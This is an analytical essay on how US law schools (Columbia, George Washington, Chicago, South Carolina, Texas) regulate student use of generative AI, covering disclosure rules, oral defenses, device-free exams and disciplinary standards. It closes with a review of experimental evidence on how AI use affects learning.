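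Zhang, Berwick and Lee surveyed 277 students, professors and staff in fall 2025 for *AI Exposure, Experience, and Attitudes at Columbia Law School*. Half wanted the school to teach with AI and let students use it. The other half chose options that would keep it from students, including 20% who also wanted to ban AI in teaching. Among students in the three-year JD program, 45% wanted the school to let students use it, compared with 70% of those in the LLM, a master's program that draws lawyers from around the world. Participation was voluntary, so the true split may differ.

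There was more agreement that the rules were inadequate. Only 17% thought the school had given enough guidance on using AI, and 57% said it had not. One respondent complained that classmates "openly flout" the rules, using AI for legal writing memos and even to answer questions in class. Another feared being suspected because of "tells" in their own prose.

### What the default rule covers

Columbia Law School defines AI broadly enough to include Grammarly and the AI features in Westlaw and Lexis. Instructors can replace the rules below, but they must do so in writing and tell students in advance.

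| Activity | Allowed by default | Not allowed by default |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | Explaining concepts, summarizing notes, practicing oral argument | |
| Research | Finding authorities, summarizing cases and scholarship | Citing an authority the student hasn't reviewed |
| Writing | Testing arguments, getting criticism, improving phrasing, correcting grammar | Having AI do the legal analysis that the assignment assesses, or compose the text |
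| Translation | Translating foreign primary sources into English | Translating the student's own writing into English to submit as original work |
| Exams | | Any use, including on take-home exams |
| Class sessions | | Any use without the instructor's permission |

The new policy is looser in some respects, but not on brainstorming. The interim policy expressly let students brainstorm paper ideas with AI. The new one doesn't list brainstorming among the permitted uses for papers, and says AI may not replace the student's role in "originating the intellectual content". But it also requires students to "deliberately choose" their arguments, and a student can do that from a list a chatbot gave her.

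At Columbia, the *Gatsby* student could therefore ask the chatbot for smoother wording, which Berkeley's default would forbid. She could probably get help reorganizing her own outline. It is less clear whether she could take her thesis from the chatbot, so she would have to ask her instructor first, as Columbia requires whenever students have any doubt.

Columbia's translation rule is hard to reconcile with its rule on phrasing. The school restricts translation because lawyers need to communicate well in English, and some assignments are meant to develop that skill. But a student may use AI to improve the clarity and tone of a clumsy English draft and not to translate a careful Spanish one, though both uses would help with the skill the rule is supposed to protect. The school may treat them differently because the first student has at least written something in English.

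For exams, Columbia Law School's faculty guide, *Effective and Inclusive Teaching*, says professors should block access to the whole laptop, not just the internet, because some AI tools run offline. It adds that there is no effective way to monitor take-home exams for AI use.

### From better phrasing to AI-generated work

The hardest distinction to draw is in the rules on writing. A student may ask AI for other ways to phrase a sentence but may not submit text that AI generated, and rewording that text afterward "does not, by itself," make it her own.

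Suppose a student is writing a seminar paper on police drones. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court held that police didn't need a warrant to look into a fenced backyard from a plane. The student thinks drones are different and drafts this paragraph:

> The plane in *Ciraolo* flew over and left, but a drone can stay above a yard for a week and record who visits and when the children play. This is much more surveillance, so it should require a warrant.

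She then uses a chatbot in four steps:

1. She asks for a more precise version of the last sentence, gets three, and picks "A week of watching reveals habits that a single flight cannot." The policy allows this. The point was already in her draft, and she judged which version expressed it best.
2. She asks for the strongest objection. The chatbot replies that any hobbyist could fly a drone over the yard, so the family can't expect privacy there. She reads more cases and writes an answer herself. This is also allowed, as testing an argument.
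3. She asks the chatbot to answer the objection for her. It writes four sentences arguing that people may expect an occasional hobbyist but not a week of continuous filming, and she pastes them in. This is prohibited, because the chatbot has done the legal analysis and composed the text.
4. She rewrites the four sentences in her own words. This is still prohibited. The wording is now hers, but the answer to the objection came from the chatbot.

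She crossed the line at the third step, when she stopped answering the objection herself. A professor who saw only the finished paper could hardly tell, because it would contain a sensible reply to a sensible objection, in her own words, whether she had stopped after the second step or the fourth.

The policy is less clear about whether she could have asked the chatbot to rephrase her whole original paragraph and accepted the result. The chatbot would have written every sentence, even though the argument was hers. The policy allows AI to improve phrasing, tone and concision and does not limit how much text it may change, but it also requires the "expression" in a paper to come from the student's own creativity and judgment. The safest reading is that she may consider suggestions one at a time but may not replace the paragraph with the chatbot's version.

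Columbia allows more AI editing than Berkeley's old policy did, so an accused student can say the AI only made permitted edits, a better excuse than grammar correction. A student who wrote the first draft herself can support her account by keeping that draft and her chat with the AI.

The example also shows that being able to defend a paper isn't enough to satisfy the policy. After the fourth step, the student may understand the reply to the objection well enough to explain it and answer questions about it, but she didn't work it out herself. Columbia requires both understanding and authorship, and a conversation with the student mainly tests understanding.

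### The duty to disclose

Columbia Law students must disclose "any use of AI that contributes to a written submission". The school says it wants AI use to be "visible rather than hidden" so that instructors can give better feedback and discuss when AI helps, and so that students have to think about whether it is keeping them from learning a skill.

The policy doesn't specify a format for the disclosure, though instructors can. Read literally, it would require students to report every comma Grammarly moved and every AI summary in Westlaw that led them to a case they used. Few students will do that. Most will probably leave out whatever seems trivial to them, and they will disagree about what that is.

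George Washington University's law school has a more precise rule. Its *AI and Legal Technology in Academic Exercises Use Policy* (2026) doesn't require students to disclose basic editing tools such as spelling and grammar checkers. Students who use AI for anything else the policy allows by default, such as research or brainstorming, must end the paper with a set statement that begins "I used Artificial Intelligence in the [insert permitted uses] of this document." They also certify that they followed the policy, used only approved tools and verified every source, and that they take "full and ultimate responsibility" for the content.

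A student who leaves out the statement is "representing that no AI was used", which is a false claim if she did use it. This makes a violation easier to prove, since the school only has to show that she used AI and didn't say so. It also makes forgetting riskier, because the policy doesn't distinguish between a student who hid a chatbot's draft and one who forgot to mention an hour of permitted brainstorming. Violations can lead to loss of credit and a mandatory report to employers or bar authorities.

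The statement's set wording also doesn't match the policy. Students may use AI features built into Google, Westlaw and Microsoft Word, but they must certify that they used only tools in the school's own menu of apps. A student who relied on an AI summary in a Google search followed the rules but may not be able to sign the statement truthfully.

The statement also gives a professor little information. For *Wording Matters* (2026), Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues interviewed 20 instructors and 20 students at US universities. Both groups liked disclosure because it was easy, but several instructors found that a single sentence could cover almost anything. One said it was "just not enough to say I use the tool", because instructors also need to know what it contributed. "I used Artificial Intelligence in the research and brainstorming of this document" would fit both a student who asked a chatbot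 for two case names and one who took her whole thesis from it.

The student with the drone paper would serve Columbia's purpose better by writing that she had asked for objections to her second section, answered one after reading more cases, and accepted a suggested wording for one sentence. That would take a minute longer, but a professor could respond to it.

### Why students disclose or hide their use

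Students may not disclose their AI use even when they are required to. Ansari cites a study of a British business school where 74% of students did not complete a mandatory AI declaration on their coursework coversheet. In a small survey at a law faculty, 71% of 94 respondents said they didn't indicate in their work when they had used AI.

Fear of the reader's reaction is a large part of why students don't disclose AI use. One student told Mehreen and colleagues that instructors would think a student who disclosed was "lazy" and give her a lower grade. This student chose instead to "pretend that I generate everything by myself". For another, acknowledging AI use was routine because the professor encouraged it and asked only for correct citations.

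The researchers also analyzed 694 policy documents from 101 universities and concluded that rules calling undisclosed AI text dishonest can push students to hide what they did, while rules holding students accountable for errors encourage openness. This is plausible, but the evidence is what 40 people said about rules they had picked from a list. Nobody compared how often students disclosed AI use under each wording. Columbia's policy contains both kinds of wording, since it refers to shared learning and responsibility but also to an "undisclosed ghostwriter".

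In *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use*, Du and He (2026) report similar findings from a larger survey of 546 students at universities in China. Students who felt they could be open without punishment or embarrassment were more willing to disclose AI use, and they tended to feel that way when they saw the rules as fair and their teachers as supportive. Stigma and unclear rules were associated with more fear of judgment, which was associated with less willingness to disclose. The survey measured what students said they would do, and they may be less honest when a grade is at stake.

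*Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention* (2026), a study of students learning academic English, found that those who thought their AI use was likely to be detected or questioned worried more about negative judgment, and that students with that worry were less willing to disclose. A school that announces a crackdown could therefore get fewer disclosures, at least from students who aren't sure whether they broke a rule.

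Their fear may be justified. University of Economics – Varna's *The Hidden Cost of Disclosure* summarizes a study by Matthew Vetter and colleagues in which students who disclosed AI use were more likely to face accusations than those who hid it. Students who disclose may also use AI more heavily, though, so disclosure may not be what led to the accusations.

Columbia's educational framing fits this research, but the policy doesn't protect students who disclose AI use. It includes no assurance that professors will ignore a disclosure when they grade. If the student in the example wrongly believed that she could have AI rephrase a whole paragraph, disclosing this would give her professor evidence of a violation, while a classmate who did the same and kept quiet would probably avoid punishment. The school could reduce this risk by responding to candid disclosures of borderline use with a conversation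 or a rewrite, and reserving misconduct cases for students who concealed what they did.

### Defending a paper in a dispute

Under the explain-and-defend standard, a professor who is suspicious of a paper can question the student instead of running a detector, which the school's own faculty guide calls "notoriously unreliable". She can ask the student who submitted the drone paper why *Ciraolo* shouldn't control, whether ten minutes of filming would also require a warrant, and which case was hardest to get around. A student who worked through the problem should have something to say about each question, even if her answers aren't very good.

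Under the policy, a student "who cannot explain and defend the work as their own" has failed to meet its expectations, so she may be in trouble even if no one can prove that AI wrote the paper. The quoted wording doesn't exempt a student who wrote a confused paper without AI and can't defend it. She presumably hasn't violated the policy, since it governs the use of AI, and a low grade would deal with the problem.

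The standard can misjudge both dishonest and honest students. A student who has AI write her paper and then studies it for an evening may defend it well. An honest student may do badly because she is nervous or wrote the paper two months ago. Students who speak English as a second language or have certain disabilities are at a further disadvantage. Ansari notes that moving from detectors to oral questioning can replace one bias with another, and that unplanned questions give inconsistent evidence. A supervised written exercise can test the same reasoning for students who can't fairly show it aloud.

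Columbia's faculty guide suggests something similar, an in-class exercise in which students extend their papers' arguments or apply them to new facts. The professor might ask the whole seminar to apply their arguments to a new court decision. Because everyone does it, the professor gets a sample of each student's unaided writing without having to accuse anyone first. Poor work would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove cheating.

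When a professor reports a student, the associate dean for student services investigates whether there is "a reasonable basis to believe" that a violation occurred. If there is, she can propose an informal resolution or, after consulting the vice dean, refer the case to the university's Center for Student Success and Intervention. Columbia Law School's *Student Conduct & Disciplinary Standards*, which still refers to the interim policy, specifically identifies AI cases as ones the school may send there.

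The AI policy doesn't set a standard of proof, but the center does. According to *Step 3*, Columbia University's guide to hearings, hearing officers may find a student responsible if it is "more likely than not" that she committed the violation. She first reviews her file, submits a statement and discusses the case with the officers, who then have ten business days to decide. Sanctions range from a warning to expulsion. She can appeal over a procedural error, new information or the severity of the sanction, but not simply because she disagrees with the finding.

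A reasonable basis for suspicion is a lower standard than "more likely than not", so a student may have to decide whether to accept an informal resolution when the evidence against her might not hold up at a hearing. The lighter outcome will be tempting, but she would first need to find out whether she will have to report it when she applies to the bar.

The policy leaves out most of what a student would want to know about evidence. It doesn't mention AI detectors or say whether a student under suspicion has to answer questions about her paper, who would ask them, or how much a poor answer would count against her. It also doesn't require students to keep drafts and chats, though these may be the best evidence of how an honest student used AI.

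New York law fills a small part of the gap. Columbia and Adelphi are both private universities in New York, so a court would apply the same limited review to Columbia as it did in Orion Newby's case. *Newby v. Adelphi University*, published on FindLaw, records that Adelphi's code of conduct required findings to rest on a preponderance of the evidence, as Columbia's center does. Adelphi's failure to consider Newby's evidence counted against it. If the student with the drone paper brings her first draft and her chats to a hearing, the officers would be wise to read them, though they don't have to believe her.

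## Chicago Law's comparison with a human helper, and its exams without devices

The University of Chicago Law School compares AI with a human helper, while Berkeley and Columbia list the uses of AI that they allow or prohibit. Chicago's default rule bars students from using AI for graded work in a way that would be plagiarism if the AI were an uncredited human author. Since the fall of 2026, the school has also relied less on catching violations. First-year students attend their core classes without laptops or phones and take the exams without internet access.

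### The human-author test

University of Chicago Law School's *Law School Policy on Generative AI* (2023, revised in 2025 and 2026) sets default rules that apply unless the instructor sets a different policy in the syllabus. By default, students may not use generative AI in exams and must write every word themselves during the exam. They may use it to study. The policy gives the example of a student preparing an exam outline who asks ChatGPT what the Supreme Court held in *Marbury v. Madison*.

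For papers, a student has to ask whether it would be plagiarism to get the same help from a person without mentioning it. Professors have always suggested topics to students, and nobody considers that plagiarism, so she may brainstorm with a chatbot. Copying a paragraph from an article without credit would be plagiarism, so she may not hand in a paragraph that a chatbot wrote. The table applies this test to seven cases. The first five follow the policy's commentary, and the last two are my reading of it.

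| What the student does | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asks AI for ideas for a paper | Asking a professor for suggestions | Allowed |
| Has AI proofread the paper | Having a friend proofread it | Allowed |
| Pastes in a paragraph by AI | Copying from an article without credit | Violation |
| Rewords a paragraph by AI | Paraphrasing an article without credit | Violation |
| Pastes in a paragraph by AI and credits the AI in a footnote | Copying from an article without credit | Violation |
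| Reads an AI summary of some cases, then reads the cases | Reading an encyclopedia entry first | Probably allowed |
| Gets a complete outline from AI | Getting one from a classmate | Unclear |

The test works well where people already agree on what human help is allowed, but it is harder to apply to the outline, because law students routinely talk through their papers with each other and schools have rarely had to say when those conversations provide too much help. The *Gatsby* student could ask for ideas at Chicago, but she would be wise to check with her instructor before accepting an outline.

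Brainstorming has a limit too, since people can plagiarize ideas as well as words. Suppose the student writing about police drones takes her answer to the main objection from a chatbot. She would have had to credit a scholar's article for the same answer, so the test seems to prohibit taking it from the chatbot, even if she writes every sentence herself.

The comparison also misses a difference in scale. A professor might spend 20 minutes suggesting topics, and then the student has to work alone. A chatbot will keep making suggestions all night, until the student has little left to think of. Each request might be acceptable if made to a human helper, but few students have ever had a human helper available for that long.

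### Why a footnote doesn't help

Normally, a student can avoid plagiarism by crediting the source. But Chicago Law applies its test as if the student hadn't credited the AI, so a paper that AI wrote in whole or in part violates the rule even if the student fully documents its use.

This makes sense because a footnote shows the professor who wrote the paragraph, but the student still hasn't written it. A reader of a published article may not mind, as long as the argument is good and the right person gets credit, but a professor is trying to find out whether the student can make the argument, and the student is supposed to learn by making it.

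According to Bloomberg Tax's *How AI is Prompting Law Schools to Revise Their Honor Codes* (2025), Chicago first applied its existing plagiarism rules to AI, then required students to cite AI-generated content. Within months it replaced that policy with one resembling Berkeley's original 2023 rule, which contained nearly the same human-author test. William Hubbard, the professor who chairs Chicago's AI committee, told Bloomberg Tax that most of his colleagues kept the default, though some had made drafting with AI part of their courses.

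Read literally, the rule goes a little too far. A student writing about judges who consult chatbots might want to quote a chatbot's answer and criticize it. The rule appears to prohibit this, because quoting a person without credit would be plagiarism and a footnote citing the chatbot doesn't count as credit. Few professors would object to such a quotation, and an exception for AI output that a paper analyzes would solve the problem.

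### What counts as AI

Chicago Law defines AI by "what a feature does at the moment you use it". A feature counts as AI if it drafts new content, makes substantive edits, or carries out multi-step tasks for the student. The same program can therefore count as AI in some uses but not others.

Under the policy, Grammarly counts as AI when it rewrites a whole sentence, but not when it underlines a missing comma, even if the software uses AI internally. Likewise, the summary a legal database generates at the top of its results counts as AI, but its finding and ranking of cases does not.

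This addresses much of the complaint about Berkeley's ban on grammar correction. At Chicago, a student with dyslexia can have software mark her spelling mistakes without asking anyone. The definition should also stay useful longer than a list of products would. But students have to notice what each button does, and a tool that corrects six mistakes in one sentence comes close to rewriting it.

A feature can count as AI and still be allowed. The drone student may read a generated summary while she researches her paper, as long as she doesn't pass off its words or arguments as her own. Reading the summary during an exam would be a violation.

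### The strategy statement of July 2026

Hubbard now doubts that such rules are enough. In the University of Chicago Law School's *UChicago Law Unveils New AI Strategy*, he called it "no longer workable" to base a policy on what students can and can't use AI for when everything they do will soon have AI built into it. The school still kept its default rule, but on 9 July it published a strategy statement that changes how students attend class, take exams and complete papers.

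The University of Chicago Law School calls its goal "AI-resilient" teaching, meaning classes and assessments that reward sustained effort and discourage students from handing the work to AI. It doesn't want to stop them from asking AI to clarify a concept before class or write practice problems. The main changes for 2026–27 are:

| Part of the program | What the statement provides | Can instructors change it? |
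|---|---|---|
| Nine core first-year courses | No laptops, tablets or phones in class | Only through limited exceptions |
| Exams in those courses | In class, without the internet, electronic files or apps | No |
| First-year legal research and writing | Writing without AI as the foundation, with AI added for research and revision | The program sets the structure |
| Electives | The same device and exam rules | Yes |
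| Substantial research paper | An added oral discussion with the supervising professor | They choose the format |
| Clinics | AI tools for real cases | Each clinic makes its own policy |

The device ban is a pilot and has exceptions. A professor can appoint "scribes" to take notes on a laptop for the whole class, or allow devices for a particular activity, such as a poll. The school also promises to accommodate disabilities as the law requires.

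The statement's exam rule doesn't require handwriting or prohibit printed notes, so a student could apparently type on a locked laptop with a paper outline beside her. Blocking files and apps as well as the internet also keeps students from using AI tools that run offline.

The statement gives two reasons for starting with the first year: new students are least able to judge what AI produces, and they need to struggle with concepts that experienced lawyers find obvious. It also calls for all sections to follow the same rules, which spares students the conflicting policies found at many universities.

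Students still have to learn to use AI. Many will need it in their first summer jobs, so the legal writing course teaches them to use it for research, revising drafts and preparing oral arguments. Instructors then review both the writing and how the student used AI. In the clinics, students working on immigration or juvenile justice cases use AI tools made for those fields. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Hub* (2026) also describes an AI Lab whose first students built LeaseChat, an application that helps people with residential leases. According to Speck's TaxProf Blog post *Hubbard* (2026), every student has had access to Claude since the university partnered with Anthropic in June.

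### How changing the conditions leaves less to prove

Chicago's statement changes the conditions in which students work, the kind of change Corbin and colleagues call structural. A conduct rule, by contrast, prohibits certain actions, and someone then has to find out whether a student broke it.

Suppose a first-year student has a chatbot summarize *Ciraolo*, the case about the backyard and the plane, instead of reading it. Her professor uses the Socratic method, questioning students about the assigned cases in front of the class, and asks her whether the result would change if the plane had circled for a week. If she had a laptop open, she could type in the question and read out the reply, but without one she has to work out the answer herself.

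The professor doesn't need to know how the student prepared, so there is no detector score, accusation or hearing. If she answers well, the summary did little harm. If she can't answer, everyone can see that she doesn't understand the case, and she will probably read the next one.

Similarly, the school still bans AI in exams, but the ban depends less on students' honesty when they can't open a chatbot. A student could still hide a phone. Julian Nyarko, who co-chairs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told Bloomberg Government that no school had brought the risk of cheating close to zero without measures such as logging keystrokes or tracking students' gaze, which schools have shown little interest in using.

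### South Carolina's honor code

The University of South Carolina School of Law took the more traditional route of adding AI to its honor code, a change Bloomberg Tax dates to the start of the 2024–25 academic year. An earlier version of the code already defined plagiarism as knowingly and falsely presenting words or thoughts as one's own original work. The current *Honor Code and Disciplinary Procedures* adds that plagiarism "includes the unauthorized use of artificial intelligence" and treats such use as presenting material from another source without credit.

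On a literal reading, a South Carolina student who breaks her instructor's rule and then footnotes the chatbot has still committed plagiarism. The result is the same as at Chicago, but the reasoning is odder, because under the code she has failed to credit a source she did credit. She might reply that she didn't "falsely" represent anything.

Under the code, whether a use is unauthorized depends on the instructor, and a student who is unsure must ask first. She can't plead ignorance afterward, because "knowingly" includes what she should have known. The earlier code already prohibited unauthorized assistance as a form of cheating, so it probably covered AI. The new sentences mainly make this harder to dispute, which is what Sara Brescia wanted for the student code in Manassas City.

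When Chicago Law suspects a violation, an investigator reports to the dean, and a panel of three professors and two students hears any contested case that has a reasonable chance of being proved. A majority must find "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the "more likely than not" used in Columbia's hearings. A detector's score alone could hardly meet that standard. The accused student may bring an adviser and question witnesses, which is fairer than what happened to Orion Newby at Adelphi.

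This protects innocent students, but a professor who has a strong suspicion and no invented citation may have no case. The stakes explain the caution, since sanctions range from an oral reprimand to expulsion, and a student who lies during the investigation can expect at least a year's suspension. South Carolina's bar authorities also ask the law school whether an applicant was ever *accused* of an honor code violation, so even a dismissed charge could come up later.

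### Oral discussion of research papers

Chicago Law can't take devices away from students writing long papers at home. The statement calls this "a particularly difficult challenge". The school won't move all writing into the classroom, because students would then no longer work on one problem for weeks.

Every student in the three-year JD program must write a substantial research paper to graduate. Starting with students who entered their second year in 2026, each must also discuss the paper in person with the supervising professor after submitting a complete draft or the final version. This can be a private conversation or a presentation to the class. The professor asks about the paper's reasoning and what follows from its arguments.

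The statement calls this an oral discussion, though Bob Ambrogi calls it an oral defense on LawSites. He thought it was perhaps the most interesting part of the strategy and preferred it to surveillance or detection software. Columbia also expects students to be able to explain and defend their work, but at Chicago everyone has the conversation, so being asked to discuss a paper doesn't imply that the professor is suspicious.

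The professor might ask the student with the drone paper what she would say about a camera on a neighbor's roof. If AI wrote her paper, she will at least have to study the argument before the meeting, so she will be less tempted to skip the thinking entirely.

As at Columbia, a student may still pass the discussion by studying, so it doesn't replace the human-author test. The statement doesn't specify what happens if she does badly. A professor who holds the discussion at the draft stage could ask her to revise the weak parts, which would help her more than a disputed misconduct case.

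The school has a second reason for the requirement, which would apply even if AI didn't exist. Lawyers have to defend their positions in court and in negotiations without time to look things up. Chicago's professors regularly present drafts to each other and take questions, and the school wants students to have the same experience.

For other upper-level writing, the school encourages but does not require professors to experiment. They might have students write short reaction papers in class, or put students with related topics on a panel.

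### The Texas memo on lost skills and class time

A July post on TaxProf Blog suggested that Chicago's school-wide rule for first-year classes was unique. It named as the closest parallel the memo that Chesney, the dean of Texas Law, sent three weeks before Chicago published its statement. The memo covers both exam integrity and what he calls "cognitive de-skilling", the loss of mental abilities when a technology takes over work that people used to do themselves.

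Chesney thinks society can do without some lost skills, such as checking in printed volumes whether later courts had overruled a case, which he learned to do in the 1990s. But he worries about people losing analysis, judgment and the ability to argue in real time, because he expects the most successful lawyers to need these along with AI skills.

He sees the greatest danger in the reading students do before class. Law students have always had shortcuts, such as commercial study guides and classmates' notes, but AI is more tempting because it is always available, private, and able to answer repeated follow-up questions. Telling students to do the hard work themselves will have a limited effect. Professors can't keep AI out of students' apartments, so the classroom becomes the only place where they can be sure students are thinking without it.

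That makes class time more valuable, unless the professor spends it lecturing. Chesney asked everyone teaching in the coming year to consider how they could use that time better, and recommended long, demanding exchanges with students who aren't looking at a screen. He admitted that he would have room to improve too if he were still teaching.

Chicago requires measures that Texas only requests. Chesney told Bloomberg Government that his approach was not "top-down", and the memo lets each professor decide on teaching methods and laptop use. This allows for differences between courses, but a student who dislikes being questioned may find sections where she can avoid it.

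Daniel Linna, the Northwestern critic of Berkeley's ban, objected that Socratic teaching doesn't scale, because a student may be called on only one to three times in a course. His estimate is plausible, since a professor who questions four students in each of 40 classes can call on each student in a section of 80 only twice. Linna would rather build AI tutors that give every student unlimited practice.

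However, as long as the professor calls on students without warning, they have to prepare for all 40 classes, so the method affects more than those two conversations. Linna's proposal is also compatible with the memo, which praises AI as a patient tutor if it asks questions instead of handing out answers. Students can practice with the tutor and then show in class whether the practice worked.

### Accommodations, notes and legal practice

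The exception for disabilities lets a student who can't write by hand for an hour keep her laptop, but if hers is the only one in the room, her classmates can guess why. Scribes would make her less conspicuous, and sharing their notes would help students who can't write quickly. The statement permits professors to appoint scribes but doesn't require it, and it has no exception for students who simply write slowly or are taking notes in a second language. Requiring a few scribes in every section would be an easy improvement.

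Many students also think they take better notes on a laptop. The University of Toronto's law school adopted a framework for professors who choose to ban laptops, rather than a blanket ban, according to TaxProf Blog's *Toronto Law's Laptop-Free Classrooms Have an AI Twist*. CBA National's *The flap over laptops* reports that many students and some practicing lawyers still opposed the framework.

Chicago replies that typing notes tends to get in the way of reflection. It appeals to its own experience and an "emerging scholarly consensus" but cites no particular study. Some of its professors had banned devices for years, and the school says that they and their students noticed better discussions. Lynch (2026) describes a similar experience outside law in *What My Students Said About a Phone and Laptop Ban*. In fall 2024, Lynch banned devices and bought notebooks for all the students, most of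 whom supported the policy and said they learned more. Students' impressions are useful, but they don't measure how much anyone learned.

The argument also predates chatbots. Chicago Law banned internet use in class in 2008, and The Harvard Crimson's *UChicago Law Bans In-Class Internet Use* reported that several Harvard professors found this excessive. One of them, Charles Nesson, called it "extremely short-sighted" to give up a chance to engage with the real world. Another, Richard Parker, restricted laptops in his own first-year classes but didn't support Chicago's ban. Distraction was already a reason to close laptops and remains one. Ambrogi finds it sensible to be strictest in the first year but isn't sure that the school needs to ban every device to do so.

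Another objection is that exams without AI don't resemble legal practice. ABA Journal's *University of Chicago Law School restricts AI, bans personal devices for 1Ls* cites a survey in which 48% of responding 2022 law graduates said AI was an important part of their work. That share may well be higher by the time current first-year students graduate.

Hubbard answers that school and work have different purposes. A shortcut that saves a lawyer time can be very damaging to a student, because "the whole point is to do things the hard way". I find this convincing for first-year exams, which never resembled practice much, since no client asks a lawyer to solve an unfamiliar problem in three hours without research. The argument would be less convincing if Chicago kept AI out of the whole degree, but the required writing course includes it. After that, students choose how many AI courses to take,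 so some will graduate with far more practice with AI than others.

### The first term

The device ban took effect in the fall, and accounts so far explain the reasons for it more than they report results. On 2 October, University of Chicago Law School's *What Role Should AI Play in Legal Education?* (2026) quoted new students. Maya Vibhakar couldn't remember when she had last taken notes by hand, but she felt positive about the ban because it would remove the temptation "to take the easy route". Vyomika Gandhi, who has degrees in psychology and neuroscience, was excited about the ban. The school chose whom to quote, and most of the comments are hopes for the year ahead.

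Grant Booker hoped AI would help him turn his notes into outlines at the end of each quarter. The ban doesn't prevent this, because the default rule allows AI for studying, and Hubbard encourages students to have it quiz them on their notes. But Chesney counts outlining among the ways students learn a course, and warns that AI can replace the learning in any of these that students do unsupervised. A student who lets AI decide which cases matter may discover gaps in her knowledge during the exam.

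Hubbard published a longer defense of the policy on 12 October, and Speck excerpts it. He argues that students must develop basic abilities without shortcuts, and that universities can teach with AI where it makes students more engaged. He doesn't report any effect of the ban on the students who had just started under it.

Professors can't learn much from grades either, because Chicago grades on a strict curve and the average would stay about the same even if every student learned more than last year's class. All first-year sections also started at the same time, so there is no section with laptops for comparison. Professors could get a better idea by reusing a question from an earlier exam and having someone grade the old and new answers together without knowing which year they came from. The question would have to be one that earlier students also answered without internet access and that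 current students haven't seen.

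## What experiments show about AI use and learning

Much of the case for the new rules rests on the claim that students who let AI do their work learn less. Kamar Samuels used this claim to defend New York's moratorium, and William Hubbard used it to defend Chicago's exams without AI. Experiments so far support part of it. Students who have AI produce the work tend to understand less afterward, but those who ask AI to explain the material sometimes learn more than they would have without it. A rule that bans both uses may therefore reduce how much some students learn.

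### Why researchers take the AI away

An essay that a student writes with a chatbot shows what the two can do together. If the *Gatsby* student gets a higher grade with ChatGPT than without it, she may understand the novel better, or the chatbot may have supplied the best paragraphs. To find out which, researchers have to test her again without the chatbot. They also need a comparison group that did the same assignment without AI, and they should assign students to the groups at random. If students choose for themselves, those who use AI may be busier or less interested to begin with.

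Early experiments with law students did not test how using AI affected their later work without it. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, had students take law exams with and without GPT-4. AI help improved their multiple-choice answers but not their complex essays, and the best students did worse with it. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, then ran the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis and found large gains in speed but only slight, inconsistent gains in quality. Law firms could use both results, but law schools would also want to know what the students could do afterward on their own.

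### Stanford's review of 1,686 papers

The most careful survey of this research is AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), which a Stanford group released on 10 November. Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers the hub had collected by the end of June could credibly test cause and effect. Most of the 52 were randomized trials.

Their strictness is useful because many other summaries are unreliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that each pooled the results of many studies on AI in education. All 39 reached positive conclusions, and the auditors found serious flaws in them. Pooling weak studies doesn't remove their errors, and it makes the result look more certain than it is.

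Walker and colleagues distinguish between using AI to produce work, such as essay text or homework answers, and using it for learning support, such as explanations, practice and feedback. They found better results for learning support, though neither use consistently improved learning.

The evidence on using AI to produce work is fairly discouraging. In one trial, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group reported spending 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Some or all of that gap may come from spending less time on the work rather than from AI itself, but saving time is one of the main reasons students use AI. In a smaller trial with 24 Canadian programming students, beginners who had ChatGPT write complete solutions did well on the task but often didn't understand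 the code.

Chatbots and AI tutors used to support learning improved test scores in several trials, but in others they did no better than a searchable textbook or ordinary practice software. Students can also misjudge what helps them learn. In a trial in England with 344 students aged 14 and 15, those who studied a text with only a chatbot understood and remembered less than those who took notes, but students preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more.

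There is very little evidence on young children. Students used AI themselves in 42 of the 52 papers, and most of these papers studied college students or other adults. The review lists no school grade below fifth. Only six papers list anyone in grades 5 through 8, and a seventh tested British students aged 13 to 15. New York's moratorium starts with two-year-olds, so for most of the grades it covers, no strong study shows whether AI helps or harms learning. Langreo (2026) reports in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* that the effects can differ with a child's age and the skill involved, so a result from college sophomores may not hold for a child who is learning to read.

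### The mathematics trial in Türkiye

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a trial that Bastani and colleagues published in PNAS in 2025. About 1,000 Turkish high school students practiced mathematics in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. One group practiced without AI. Another used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, which would solve the problems if asked. A third used a tutoring version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

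The main result, as summarized in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), is that students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the group without AI during practice, then 17% worse on the exam. A teacher who looked only at the practice work would have concluded that the chatbot was helping students learn.

The tutoring version largely avoided this harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that students who used it scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the later test than users of the ordinary chatbot. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.18 would move a student from the middle of a typical class of 100 past about seven classmates. But a school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor needs evidence that it teaches more than ordinary practice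 does, which is a stronger result than avoiding harm.

Tutors don't always teach better by withholding answers. In a 2026 trial in Walker's review, 199 US college students got AI feedback on a set of tasks. Those who got the answer and an explanation immediately did better afterward than those who first got encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues suggest that the two trials may differ because teachers supplied the guidance in Türkiye, while the AI wrote its own in the newer trial. If so, much of the benefit in Türkiye came from the teachers' knowledge of where students go wrong.

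### Homework before and after ChatGPT

The Turkish students used AI in sessions that researchers organized. Rismanchian and colleagues looked for its effect on ordinary practice, using 3.2 million interactions that US students in fifth grade through college had with ALEKS, an online mathematics platform.

The researchers couldn't see who was using a chatbot, so they compared word problems with problems that require reading or drawing a graph. A student can paste a word problem into ChatGPT in seconds, but a graph problem is harder to enter. If students were using AI to skip the work, their behavior should have changed more on the word problems.

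After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the word problems when nobody was supervising them. When they later faced similar problems under supervision, their odds of a correct answer had fallen by about 25% relative to the graph problems. A drop of that size in the odds would take a student from getting 80% of these problems right to 75%.

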